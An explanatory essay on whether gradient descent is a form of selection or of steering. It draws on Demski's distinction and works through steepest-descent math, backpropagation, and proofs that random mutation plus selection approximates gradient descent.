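# Is gradient descent a form of selection? Comparing nearby variants, steering one model, and whether the two differ

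## What do selection and steering mean, and why is gradient descent hard to place?

Gradient descent is an optimization procedure, which means it looks for the settings that make some quantity as small as possible. Engineers use it to train neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models and image recognisers. They start with a network that performs badly, measure its error, work out which small change to its internal numbers would reduce the error fastest, make that change, and repeat. Almost all training in deep learning uses small variations on this procedure, according to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021).

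Some researchers say that gradient descent selects, because it finds one network that scores well out of an enormous number of possible networks, roughly as a breeder keeps the best animals of a litter. Others say that it steers, because only one network exists at any moment and the procedure corrects that network over and over. The two descriptions seem to conflict, yet both fit the same few lines of code.

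### Parameters, loss and the gradient step

For the purposes of training, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) writes it as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the model does. A model that predicts the price of a house as w times its floor area plus b has two parameters, w and b, while a large language model has hundreds of billions. If a model has d parameters, each complete setting of them is a point in d-dimensional space, and changing the model means moving that point.

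The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does. On one training example, it measures the gap between the model's output and the correct one, for instance as the square of the difference. The model's overall loss, L(θ), is the average over all the training examples. Developers want a low loss on every case the model will ever be given, but, as the *Lectures* point out, nobody knows the full distribution of those cases, so developers use the average over the training data instead.

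With only two parameters, we can picture the loss as a landscape, where the parameters give the position and the loss gives the height. The table below shows the height for an invented loss, L = a² + 3b², at different settings of a and b.

| | a = −1 | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **b = 2** | 13 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 21 |
| **b = 1** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| **b = 0** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
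| **b = −1** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 |

The ground forms a valley with its lowest point at a = 0, b = 0. Suppose the model is currently at a = 2, b = 1, where the loss is 7. The gradient is the list of slopes at that point, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter alone increases. Differentiating the loss gives slopes of 2a = 4 for a and 6b = 6 for b. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a gradient step goes the opposite way. It multiplies the gradient by a small positive number, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the parameters. With η = 0.1, the model moves to a = 1.6, b = 0.4, where the loss is 3.04. The slopes there are 3.2 and 2.4, so a second step takes the model to a = 1.28, b = 0.16, where the loss is about 1.72. Neither step used the losses in the other nineteen cells of the table.

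Slopes describe the loss only near the model's current parameters. With η = 0.5, the first step would have carried the model across the valley to a = 0, b = −2, where the loss is 12, higher than at the start. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* states that a step is guaranteed to lower the loss when the learning rate is sufficiently small.

To compute the exact gradient one must go through every training example at every step, which is far too slow for large data sets. Practitioners therefore use minibatch stochastic gradient descent, or minibatch SGD. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) sets out the routine: average the loss over a small sample of the data, take the gradient of that average, multiply it by the learning rate and subtract. In the notation of *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) the update at step k is

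θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η g⁽ˢ⁾(θₖ),

where g⁽ˢ⁾ is the gradient estimated from S randomly drawn examples. The estimate is unbiased, which means that over many draws its average equals the full gradient. Any single estimate is off by some amount, and a step that lowers the loss on its own minibatch may raise it on the data as a whole. Real loss surfaces are also rougher than the valley in the table. *Dive into Deep Learning* mentions their many minima (hollows from which every direction leads up) and saddle points (level spots from which some directions lead up and others down).

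*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), for example, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with 552 billion parameters in its main body on 45 trillion tokens, the fragments of text and images that such a model takes in. Each step used 100.6 million tokens, so the run took about 447,000 steps. The learning rate rose during the first 2,000 steps, stayed at 0.00026 for more than half of the run, and then fell to a tenth of that value. DeepSeek's update rules, chiefly Muon and AdamW, rescale the gradient and blend it with earlier ones before updating the parameters. Each step still moves one set of parameters once, in one estimated direction.

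### Demski's two kinds of optimization

The distinction between selection and steering goes back to the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski (2019), who proposed in *Selection vs Control* to split optimization processes into two kinds. He started from Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that one can measure the power of an optimization process by how small a target it hits within a space of possibilities. Demski asked what kind of space this is, and found that the answer differs from case to case. He had no formal definitions, so he explained the two kinds through examples. LessWrong's index entry on the subject, also titled *Selection vs Control*, which he edited in 2021, calls them "analogous-but-distinct concepts".

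His central example of selection is simulated annealing, an old general-purpose search algorithm. It keeps one candidate, makes a random change to it, and measures the loss of the result. If the loss falls, the changed candidate replaces the old one. If the loss rises by Δ, the algorithm still accepts the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that the programmer lowers as the search goes on. On the map above, a search at a = 2, b = 1 that tries a = 1, b = 1 finds a loss of 4 and moves there. If it tries a = 3, b = 1, it finds a loss of 12, a rise of 5. It would accept that move 37% of the time at temperature 5, and less than 1% of the time at temperature 1. Accepting bad moves early on lets the search climb out of shallow hollows.

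Four features make this a selection process in Demski's sense. The algorithm can build any element of the search space (his example of an element is a particular combination of weights, or parameters, for a neural network). It gets direct feedback on the quality of each element it builds. That quality does not depend on what the algorithm tried earlier, and only the final output counts. He described this as selecting "between a number of explicitly given possibilities".

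Demski's example of the other kind, which he called control, is a heat-seeking missile. It uses readings from its heat sensors to correct its course with fins or thrusters while it flies. It travels only one path, and each correction affects both the outcome and what the missile can still reach afterwards. It gets full feedback only at the end, when it can no longer use it. The target it hits is small only in comparison with all the other places where it might have ended up. Demski thinks this makes a controller's power much harder to measure than a selector's. The output of simulated annealing can be compared with a randomly chosen element of an explicit list, but for a missile somebody has to decide which flights that never took place belong in the comparison.

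*Control vs Selection*, a later essay by another writer, restates the contrast using the missile, which "iteratively steers" towards more heat. A selector with the same target could teleport to any point in space and back, and would check different places this way before choosing one.

Selection is optimization by evaluating several options and keeping or favouring the better ones. Steering is what Demski calls control, applied to the parameters of one model, which are corrected repeatedly along a single path. "Steering" is the better word for neural networks because "control" in AI safety already means keeping an untrusted system from doing harm.

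### Where gradient descent falls

At first sight, gradient descent looks like steering, as in the missile example. DeepSeek trained a single network throughout the main phase of its run, and each of the 447,000 steps started where the previous one ended. (In a later phase, the company merged copies from separate runs.) The gradient corresponds to the missile's heat sensor and the subtraction to its fins.

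Hu and Lessard (2017), in *Control Interpretations for First-Order Optimization Methods*, express this likeness mathematically by treating the gradient as the quantity under regulation and the update rule as the controller that has to bring it to zero. Gradient descent is then pure integral control, in which the controller's output is a running total of the errors so far. A car's cruise control works this way when it keeps opening the throttle while the speed is below the set value and stops adjusting only when the error is gone. In gradient descent the running total is the parameters themselves, because the current parameters equal the starting parameters minus η times the sum of all the gradients so far. Hu and Lessard assume that the gradient vanishes at a single point, which is not true of a neural network's loss surface, so their results on how fast the method converges do not carry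 over directly. The update rule is still an integral controller, because that follows from the formula without this assumption.

Other features of gradient descent make it look more like selection. Developers judge training by its final output, as people judge any offline search, and do not care what the network does halfway through. Demski remarks that one is content to run gradient descent for millions of iterations before anything interesting happens, provided that something eventually does. A missile that wanders for most of its flight, by contrast, has probably missed. Engineers can also build any setting of the parameters directly, because the parameters are numbers in a file, whereas a missile has to fly to each position. On a fixed set of data, the loss of a given setting does not depend on how training reached it.

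Engineers can also return a network to an earlier state, whereas a missile cannot resume its flight from a point it has already passed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on an earlier family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes sudden spikes in the loss during training. DeepSeek's engineers first responded by restoring an earlier saved state of the network, but the spikes came back. They then added a mechanism that detects a spike, goes back a short way and runs a modified training routine for a while before returning to the normal one. However, engineers added this rollback to gradient descent, and the update rule itself contains no instruction to undo a step that increased the loss.

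Demski names stochastic gradient descent and a chess program's search through possible moves as cases where feedback is imperfect, and he places both "solidly" on the selection side. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), the paper that prompted his essay, asks when a trained network might itself become an optimizer, with an objective that could differ from the one its developers trained it on. The paper counts learning algorithms as optimizers because they "search through a space of possible parameters". It also describes the training procedure, conventionally some form of gradient descent, as selecting between different possible systems.

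But Demski's verdict sits awkwardly with his own definition. If selection means choosing among explicitly given possibilities, it is hard to say what the possibilities are at any one step of gradient descent. The procedure runs one network on one minibatch, computes a direction and moves. It measures the loss of the new network only after the move, on different data, and by then the old network is gone unless somebody saved a copy. The single path cannot be what makes the difference, since simulated annealing also carries one candidate along by small changes. The difference lies in the order of events: annealing builds the neighbouring candidate and measures it before the decision to move, and gradient descent moves without having measured any neighbour at all. Demski comes close to this point when he discusses local search, the family of methods that consider only small modifications of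 the latest option. He compares it to a controller at work inside a search, which is a fair picture of gradient descent but leaves open how much of the optimizing each part does. (He also tried several criteria for a sharp boundary between the two kinds, and was satisfied with none of them.)

Three easily confused questions follow. The first is whether a single gradient step compares variants, and if so, which ones. A variant here is any model that a small change to the current parameters would produce, whether or not anyone builds it. Annealing compares variants by testing them. A gradient step doesn't test any, but the slopes of 4 and 6 in the worked example already imply that lowering b slightly would help more than lowering a by the same amount.

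Another question is whether selection and steering differ in kind or only in degree. Training procedures vary in how many variants they build at each step, from two to thousands, and in how much they change the parameters. If adjusting numbers like these gradually turns a clear case of selection into a gradient step, then selection and steering are two ends of a scale, and gradient descent has a position on it.

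The choice of word may also make no real difference. Two people could agree on every parameter, loss and gradient in a training run and disagree only about whether to call it selection or steering. Their disagreement would be substantive if the two descriptions led them to expect different results, such as different final networks from the same starting point and the same loss. The remaining question is whether any experiment has a result that one description predicts and the other rules out.

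## In what sense does one gradient step compare nearby variants?

The essay *Optimisation* divides optimizing processes into predictive and selective ones, and lists gradient descent as selective. A predictive process works from predictions about how to reach an outcome, as a hacker does when planning a way into a secure system. A selective process produces things that reach the outcome without planning for it, as when bacteria develop resistance to antibiotics. In a forum discussion of the essay, one reader objected that gradient descent has "no pool of candidates, no acceptance / rejection, no competition, really". Another answered that one could see it as "selecting among all the possible local steps", with the gradient giving each step a rough score.

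As a piece of mathematics, the answer is correct for small steps, and the proof takes a few lines.

### Ranking variants by their slopes

Write g for the gradient at the current parameters θ, and δ for a small change to them. Like g, δ is a list of d numbers, one for each parameter. Calculus gives

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ.

The dot product g·δ multiplies each slope by the change in its parameter and adds up the results. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the rate at which a function changes along a direction. The error in the approximation shrinks with the square of the size of δ, so for small changes the dot product accounts for nearly all the change in the loss.

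A single list of d slopes therefore gives a predicted loss for each of the infinitely many variants near the current model. Sorting the variants by g·δ, most negative first, ranks them from lowest predicted loss to highest.

Without a limit on the size of δ there would be no winner, because doubling a good change doubles the predicted improvement. So suppose that only variants within a distance r of the current model compete. The dot product equals |g||δ| cos φ, where the bars stand for length and φ is the angle between the gradient and the change. It is lowest when δ has the full length r and points directly against the gradient. The winner is

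δ = −r g/|g|,

with a predicted improvement of r|g|. A gradient step with learning rate η is this winner for a ball of radius r = η|g|.

The derivation uses the approximate loss, but the result also holds for the true loss in the limit of a small ball. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) states that as the ball shrinks towards zero, the direction from its centre to the point with the lowest true loss converges to that of the negative gradient. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, rely on the same fact when they compare minibatch SGD with a procedure that actually tests random mutations. They argue that at a low learning rate, an SGD step lands on the best parameters within a small ball, as measured on the current minibatch.

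### A worked example

Take a model with two parameters, x and y, and the loss L = ½(x² + 4y²). At x = 2, y = 1 the loss is 4 and the slopes are 2 for x and 4 for y. A gradient step with η = 0.1 moves the model to (1.8, 0.6), a distance of about 0.447. The table compares this variant with six others at the same distance from (2, 1).

| Variant | New (x, y) | Change in loss predicted from the slopes | Actual change |
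|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | (1.800, 0.600) | −2.00 | −1.660 |
| True best at this distance | (1.746, 0.632) | −1.98 | −1.677 |
| Lower x and y equally | (1.684, 0.684) | −1.90 | −1.647 |
| Lower y only | (2.000, 0.553) | −1.79 | −1.389 |
| Lower x only | (1.553, 1.000) | −0.89 | −0.794 |
| Move at right angles to the gradient | (2.400, 0.800) | 0.00 | +0.160 |
| Move along the gradient | (2.200, 1.400) | +2.00 | +2.340 |

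The predicted sizes are off by up to about 0.4, but the predicted order has only one mistake, at the top. The gradient step lowers the loss to 2.34, while the best variant at the same distance lowers it to about 2.323. That variant lowers x a little more and y a little less. The loss curves four times as sharply in y as in x, so the benefit of lowering y diminishes sooner, which slopes measured at the starting point don't reflect.

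With η = 0.01, a tenth of the distance, the gradient step reaches a loss of 3.8034, and the best variant at that distance has a loss only about 0.000015 lower. The gap between them has shrunk more than a thousandfold, from 0.017, while the improvement in loss has shrunk only about eightfold, from 1.66 to 0.197. On any smooth loss with a nonzero gradient, the gap shrinks at least as fast as the cube of the distance, and the improvement shrinks roughly in proportion to the distance. A small enough gradient step therefore achieves practically all the improvement available within that distance.

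The correspondence breaks down when the step is large. With η = 0.5 the model lands on (1, −1), where the loss is 2.5. Extrapolating from the slopes at the starting point gives a fall of 10, which is impossible because the loss starts at 4 and cannot go below zero. The step has length √5, which is also the distance from the starting point to (0, 0), where the loss is zero. Yet ranking the two variants by those slopes puts (1, −1) ahead of (0, 0).

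### A price on distance instead of a limit

Engineers fix the learning rate and not the radius, so the size of the ball changes from one step to the next as the slopes get steeper or flatter. A second way of writing the comparison fits this practice better. Give every variant the score

g·δ + |δ|²/(2η),

which is the predicted change in the loss plus a charge that grows with the square of the distance moved. Completing the square turns the score into |δ + ηg|²/(2η) − η|g|²/2. Only the first part depends on δ. It is never negative, and it is zero only at δ = −ηg, so the ordinary gradient step has the lowest score of all variants, near or far. In the example with η = 0.1, the step has a predicted change of −2 and a charge of 1, for a score of −1, while leaving the model alone scores 0.

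The learning rate here sets how heavily distance counts against improvement. *Natural Neural Networks* (2015) derives the same form and makes the same point, that the learning rate controls the distance between successive parameter settings. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) extends the idea to learning algorithms in general, which he describes as maximizing improvement minus a penalty for distance moved.

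A step lowers the loss if the learning rate is small enough, and *New insights* specifies how small. The penalised form is more useful here than the ball. If 1/η is at least as large as the sharpest curvature anywhere on the loss surface, the current loss plus a variant's score is never lower than that variant's true loss. The winner therefore cannot have a higher loss than the model it replaces. The sharpest curvature in the example is 4, so the guarantee holds for learning rates up to 0.25. At η = 0.1, the guaranteed loss is at most 3, and the step reaches 2.34. Learning rates this small make progress slow in directions where the surface is nearly flat.

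### The winner depends on the measure of distance

Both forms measure distance in a straight line through parameter space. The loss doesn't require this, and other measures give different winners. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, prove the penalised result for every norm, meaning any consistent rule for assigning a length to a change. They show that several popular training methods make the same comparison under different norms.

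Suppose that the distance between two models is the largest change in any single parameter. Each parameter can then change by the full distance allowed without restricting the others, so the problem splits into a separate one for each parameter, as *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) shows for the entries of a weight matrix. The best variant moves every parameter by the same amount, each against its own slope. This is sign descent, which uses only the sign of each slope. If distance is instead the sum of the sizes of all the changes, the best variant changes only the parameter with the steepest slope. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) identifies this as a version of coordinate descent, which changes one parameter at a time.

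In the worked example, the step starts from (2, 1), and each allowance is set so that the predicted fall, based on the slopes, is exactly 2. The three measures then give different models. Straight-line distance gives (1.8, 0.6), with a true loss of 2.34. The largest-change measure gives (1.67, 0.67), with a true loss of 2.28, and the sum gives (2, 0.5), with a true loss of 2.5.

These alternatives matter in practice. Bernstein and Newhouse show that Adam, the method from which DeepSeek's AdamW descends, becomes sign descent when its running averages are turned off. Shampoo, another optimizer, likewise reduces to the comparison under the spectral norm, which measures a change to a layer by the most it can stretch an input vector. The averages affect the updates in both methods, and Bernstein and Newhouse think their precise role is probably still an open problem, so the match with the methods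 engineers use is only approximate.

Another weakness of straight-line distance is that it depends on how the parameters are stored. Suppose an engineer stores v = 2y in place of y. The loss becomes ½(x² + v²), the model behaves exactly as before, and at the same starting point both slopes are now 2. A gradient step with η = 0.1 takes v from 2 to 1.8, so y falls to 0.9 instead of 0.6. The change of units alone has changed which nearby variant the procedure picks.

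Natural gradient descent avoids the problem by measuring how much a change alters what the model does. It applies to models that output probabilities, and it uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. *Revisiting natural gradient for deep networks* (Pascanu and Bengio, 2013) derives the method by finding which small change lowers the loss most among those that shift the model's output distribution by a fixed amount. The method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. Because the outputs do not depend on how the model is parameterized, the direction in which its behaviour changes does not depend on it either, at least for small steps.

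So "the best nearby variant" is incomplete until we specify how to measure distance. For any update that goes downhill, we can construct a measure that makes it the best one available. The thesis is therefore a definite claim about an optimizer only if the measure is fixed before the step. Bernstein and Newhouse require this in their definition of steepest descent, and plain gradient descent meets the requirement.

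### Backpropagation gives the ranking without trials

Gradient descent gets its slopes from backpropagation, which works on a single run of the current model.

Suppose a model predicts a house price as w times the floor area plus b, in convenient units. With w = 2, b = 1 and an area of 3, it predicts 7. If the true price is 5, the squared error is 4. Backpropagation works backwards from this error. Raising the prediction slightly would raise the error at a rate of 2 × (7 − 5) = 4. The prediction rises by 3 for each unit of w, because the area is 3, and by 1 for each unit of b. Multiplying these rates by 4 gives a slope of 12 for w and 4 for b. We can use these two slopes to estimate how the error would change for nearby variants without trying them. Raising w by 0.01 and lowering b by 0.02 should raise the error by 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04, to 4.04. The variant's actual error is 4.0401.

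A deep network has many more links in the chain, but the procedure is the same. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes it as passing the sensitivity of the error backwards from the output. With the parameters held fixed, the forward run records its intermediate results, and the backward run uses them to compute one slope for every parameter.

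The alternative to backpropagation is to change each parameter in turn, run the model and note the difference, which takes at least one extra run per parameter. For the main body of DeepSeek's network, that would mean 552 billion runs for a single gradient. Backpropagation typically takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as one run, whatever the number of parameters, according to *Gradients without Backpropagation*. *Automatic Differentiation in ROOT* (2020) compared the two methods on functions with up to 20,480 inputs. With n inputs, backpropagation was about n/4 times as fast on a simple sum, or roughly 5,000 times at the largest size, and about n/25 times as fast on a more complicated function.

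Trying random directions is no substitute for that many runs. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/√d, so when d is large the two are almost at right angles. With 552 billion parameters, a random variant would typically gain or lose only about 1/743,000 as much as the best variant at the same distance would gain. *How to guess a gradient* (2023) studied ways to make better guesses and reported that all such approaches still fell short of backpropagation on larger problems.

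Guesses averaged over every direction, however, recover the gradient exactly. *Noise-based reward-modulated learning* (2025) rewrites the gradient step as an average of all directions, each multiplied by the slope along it. In the two-parameter example, the four directions that raise or lower x or y alone are enough. Their slopes are 2, −2, 4 and −4, so the average of slope times direction is (1, 2), and multiplying by the number of dimensions, two, gives the gradient, (2, 4). The same step is both the best variant in a small ball and a weighted average of all the directions it could have taken. Either reading fits a definition of selection as keeping or favouring the better options, if options that nobody builds can count.

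### Is the comparison only a way of speaking?

The reader who noticed that there is no pool of candidates could accept every formula above and still object. Rainwater on a hillside also runs down the steepest slope, and nobody thinks that it compares routes. A mathematician can describe its path as the best of all possible small movements, but that is a fact about slopes and doesn't make the stream a selection process. On this view, gradient descent computes a direction and moves, and the rejected variants exist only in the mathematical description.

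Defenders of the thesis can reply that the ranking is real information. Anybody can test it by building the variants and measuring their losses, as in the table above. The training procedure uses considerable computation to obtain it, and the step depends on it, since different slopes would have led to a different model. Rain moves downhill without anything first working out the slopes.

The reply is sound but incomplete. The ranking of all variants at a given distance by slope determines the gradient's direction, and the direction determines the ranking, so a procedure that has the gradient also has the ranking implicitly. But gradient descent never calculates g·δ for any particular variant. It computes g and subtracts a multiple of it, though the ranking can be derived from g. "Implicit comparison" is a fair name for this. Whether it is enough for selection depends on whether selection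 requires the variants to actually exist.

An implicit comparison also differs from a real one in its results. At a saddle point such as (0, 0) on the surface ½(x² − y²), both slopes are zero, so the predicted change is zero for every variant and gradient descent stays where it is. A procedure that built the variant at (0, 0.1) would find a slightly lower loss and could move there. Real trials measure the actual loss, including the effects of curvature, but only for the variants tested, while the gradient gives a prediction for all nearby variants at once based only on the slope.

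Gradient descent therefore fits awkwardly in the essay that started the discussion, which classes it as selective even though each step relies on a forecast of what small changes would do. That forecast covers only the next step and has nothing to do with any plans inside the network being trained.

### Minibatches change the ranking at every step

In practice the slopes come from a minibatch, so they rank the variants by predicted loss on a small sample of the data. Suppose the two-parameter model has only two training examples. At (2, 1), the slopes for x and y are −1 and 5 on the first example, and 5 and 3 on the second. They average to 2 and 4, the slopes of the full gradient. For a variant with x lower by 0.1, the predicted change in loss is +0.1 on the first example and −0.5 on the second. The average is −0.2, which matches the full gradient's prediction. This holds for every variant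 because the predicted change is linear in the slopes. Any one minibatch may put the variants in the wrong order, but the errors in the predicted changes cancel over many draws.

The errors may not cancel once a procedure has picked the best variant. Plain gradient steps on the two examples average out to the full gradient step, but sign steps do not. The sign step on the first example raises x and the one on the second lowers it by the same amount, so x does not change on average, although a step on the full data would lower it. *Which Geometry on Which Layer?* (2026) gives a lower limit on the expected progress of a sign step, equal to the sum of the sizes of the true slopes minus twice the expected total error in them. In the example this limit is 6 − 2 × 4 = −2, so it does not guarantee any progress, even though the two sign steps achieve two thirds of the progress that the full data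 would allow.

Frank says that sampling a batch of gradients turns stochastic gradient descent into a "quasi-population method". But the members of the batch are different training examples, and their gradients are all computed with the same model parameters.

Each step moves the centre of the ball, so the next minibatch ranks a new set of neighbours. DeepSeek's run repeated this about 447,000 times. A variant that came a close second in one round was not compared in the next, even if the next minibatch would have ranked it first.

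## When does random mutation plus selection turn into gradient descent?

A gradient step ranks nearby variants without building them, whereas mutate-and-select procedures build each variant by perturbing the parameters at random, measure its loss, and keep or discard it. These procedures never calculate a gradient, but several proofs show that they still move the model against it on average when the perturbations are small enough. The proofs differ in their assumptions and in how closely they show the procedures match gradient descent.

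Yin, Rudolph and Schwefel treated evolutionary algorithms as recursive random procedures, related their discrete steps to continuous motion, and gave conditions under which they converge. In the 1990s, physicists had a related result about simulating a particle by nudging it at random and accepting or rejecting each nudge according to the change in its energy. When the nudges are small, the simulated particle moves like one drifting toward lower energy through a thick fluid while heat jostles it. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2021) applies this result to neural networks, treating the parameters as the particle's position and the loss as its energy.

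### One network, one mutation at a time

The procedure adds an independent random number to every parameter of a single network, then measures the mutated network's loss. The random numbers come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The procedure keeps or rejects the mutant by the rule of simulated annealing at a constant temperature T. A mutant whose loss is higher by ΔL is kept with probability e^(−βΔL), where β = 1/T. Whitelam and colleagues call this procedure neuroevolution, but they use the word more narrowly than most, because the procedure has no population and no exchange between networks.

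To see where the gradient comes from, take a small mutation δ, which changes the loss by about g·δ, and its mirror image −δ, which is equally likely. One of the two lowers the loss and the other raises it by the same amount. The procedure always keeps the improvement. It keeps the other with probability e^(−β|g·δ|), which is about 1 − β|g·δ| when that change is small. If it always kept both, the two moves would cancel. Because it sometimes rejects the worse one, the pair has an average move of −½β(g·δ)δ. Averaged over all mutations, (g·δ)δ equals σ²g, because mutations of different parameters are independent and each has variance σ². The average move per trial is therefore

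−(βσ²/2) g,

which is a gradient step with learning rate βσ²/2.

In the two-parameter example from the previous section, the slopes at (2, 1) are 2 for x and 4 for y. With σ = 0.01 and β = 1, the procedure keeps every mutation that lowers x by 0.01 and about 98% of those that raise it by 0.01. The average move per trial is −0.0001 for x and −0.0002 for y. A typical mutation moves each parameter by 0.01, 50 to 100 times as far, and the procedure accepts nearly all mutations, so most of its movement is random.

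A stricter rule keeps a mutation only if the loss does not rise, which corresponds to β = ∞. The approximation 1 − β|g·δ| no longer works, so the derivation has to change. Split the mutation into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. To first order, only the part along the gradient affects the loss, so the procedure accepts the mutation exactly when that part is negative or zero. The part at right angles is as likely to point one way as the other and averages to zero. The part along the gradient is a Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, and if we count rejected mutations as moves of zero, its average is −σ/√(2π), or about −0.4σ. The average move per trial is

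−(σ/√(2π)) g/|g|.

In the example this comes to −0.0018 for x and −0.0036 for y, almost eighteen times as far as with β = 1. Under the strict rule, the average move doesn't depend on the gradient's length. It would be the same on a slope ten times as gentle, whereas at β = 1 it would be ten times smaller. Whitelam and colleagues describe this as clipped gradient descent, but "normalised" is more exact, since clipping usually shortens only gradients that exceed some threshold. The formula also matches the previous section's expression for the best variant within a ball, −r g/|g|, with r = 0.4σ. On average, then, testing one random variant at a time leads to the variant that an ideal comparison would pick from a somewhat smaller ball.

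The mutations determine which variants count as nearby. Whitelam and colleagues also derive the case in which each parameter has its own mutation size σᵢ. At finite β, each parameter then has its own learning rate, βσᵢ²/2. Changing the units of the parameters therefore changes this procedure's path too, unless the engineer rescales the mutations to match.

### How noisy is a single run?

These formulas give averages, and a single run can look quite different. For a network with 7,489 parameters, the number in the larger of the networks that Whitelam and colleagues trained under the strict rule, the average move per trial is 0.4σ. The random part has variance σ²/2 for each parameter, half that of the mutations, because the procedure rejects half of them. Over all the parameters, its typical length is √(7,489/2) σ, or about 61σ. One trial therefore moves the network about 150 times as far at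 random as against the gradient, and gives almost no information about the gradient's direction.

As long as the gradient keeps roughly the same direction, the systematic part grows in proportion to the number of trials, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. The systematic part overtakes the random part after πd trials, where d is the number of parameters, which is about 23,500 trials for this network.

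Smaller mutations also bring the network's path closer to gradient descent, but only over many trials. Within one trial, the movement along the gradient and the random scatter shrink together. If mutations are a hundred times smaller, the network needs a hundred times as many trials to travel the same distance, but the total scatter falls to a tenth. In the limit of tiny mutations, even a single run under the strict rule follows the path of normalised gradient descent, at least until it comes close to a minimum.

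At finite β, smaller mutations do not have this benefit. The systematic move shrinks with σ² and the random one with σ, so the number of trials needed to cover a fixed distance grows as 1/σ², and the accumulated scatter stays the same. Whitelam and colleagues show that a long enough run visits each setting of the parameters with a probability proportional to e^(−βL), so it favours low losses but does not settle at a minimum.

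At finite β, the remedy is to average over many runs from the same start, but this average does not always follow gradient descent. The average network moves according to the average of the runs' gradients. That equals the gradient at the average network only if the runs stay close together, or if the slopes change in proportion to distance, as in a simple bowl. If half of the runs fall into one valley and half into another, the average network may end up on the ridge between them, where gradient descent would not stay.

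### The simulations

Whitelam and colleagues tested the strict rule on a 90-parameter network with one hidden layer of 30 units, trained to reproduce one period of a sine wave at 1,000 points. They compared the rule with normalised gradient descent that moved 0.00001 per step, using mutations small enough that ten trials corresponded to one gradient step. Individual runs fluctuated around the gradient-descent path. The average over 1,000 runs came close to that path, though the largest weights differed somewhat. The average loss also matched.

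The comparison of all 90 weights came after a million steps of gradient descent and ten million trials for each mutating network. If the loss surface neither amplified nor damped the deviations, chance alone would have scattered a run by about 0.05 over a path of length 10. This small scatter explains why single runs stayed so near the path even though each trial was mostly noise. Together, the 1,000 runs took ten billion trials to follow a million gradient steps on a tiny network.

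A deeper network, with eight hidden layers of 32 units and 7,489 parameters, gave similar results. Whitelam and colleagues averaged 100 runs and found the average network essentially identical to the one that gradient descent produced. When they made the mutations a thousand times larger, so that a single trial corresponded to 100 gradient steps, the two no longer matched. In the smaller network, they could track the loss over a range of mutation sizes. The procedure departed from gradient descent but still learned when mutations were somewhat larger, and it failed to learn within any practical time when they were very large.

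They also ran the finite-β version, with β = 1,000, on a one-layer network with 256 hidden units. Single runs looked little like the gradient-descent path, but the average of 1,000 runs roughly followed it. The average differed most from the path early in training, when the loss fell quickly, and smaller mutations reduced that difference.

The simulations confirm the algebra for finite mutations, but they are easy cases. The networks learned a smooth curve with a single input, and every trial measured the loss on the whole data set, so there was no sampling error. The proof holds for any architecture, but Whitelam and colleagues expect the mutation size that counts as small to depend on the network and the task. To check whether mutations are small enough without computing gradients, they suggest running the procedure at several mutation sizes, rescaling time accordingly, and seeing whether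 the results agree.

### A parent against its mutant

A proof posted on an online AI safety research forum starts from biology instead of physics. A parent has two offspring, a perfect clone and a mutant, and only one of them becomes the parent of the next generation. The mutation is equally likely to point in any direction. The mutant's chance of winning depends only on how much fitter it is than the clone, and never decreases as the mutant gets fitter. The model does not require a specific formula for that chance. A "step" is the change made by a winning mutant, however many generations of clones come before it.

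The proof uses symmetry. For an infinitesimal mutation, the difference in fitness depends only on the mutation's length and on its angle to the fitness gradient. For every mutation that leans to one side of the gradient there is an equally likely one that leans equally far to the other side, with the same chance of winning, so sideways movements cancel. Along the gradient they don't cancel, because uphill mutants win more often than downhill ones. The expected step therefore points along the fitness gradient or, with loss in place of fitness, against the loss gradient. (If the chance of winning did not respond to small differences in fitness at all, the expected step would be zero.)

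A short calculation also gives the size of the step. Let p(x) be the mutant's chance of winning when its loss is lower than the clone's by x, and suppose that p is smooth around x = 0 and positive there. For small Gaussian mutations the expected step is then

−σ² (p′(0)/p(0)) g,

where p′(0) is the rate at which the chance rises at x = 0. This is gradient descent with a constant learning rate. With the common S-shaped rule p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−βx)), the learning rate is βσ²/2, the same as for Whitelam's procedure at finite β. If p instead jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, as under the strict rule, the expected step has a fixed length. So what matters for the learning rate is how the selection rule treats variants that are almost equally good.

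The basic model rests on six assumptions:

- a fixed fitness function
- a genome that consists of a fixed number of continuously adjustable values
- mutations with no preferred direction
- mutations of infinitesimal size
- a population of one or two
- no exchange of genes.

None of these conditions holds fully in nature, as the forum post acknowledges. If mutations favour certain directions, the expected step no longer points exactly along the gradient. DNA changes in discrete letters, so strictly speaking there is no gradient, only differences between neighbouring sequences. If fitness depends on what other organisms do, what selection favours changes as the population evolves. The post compares this to training a game-playing program against copies of itself.

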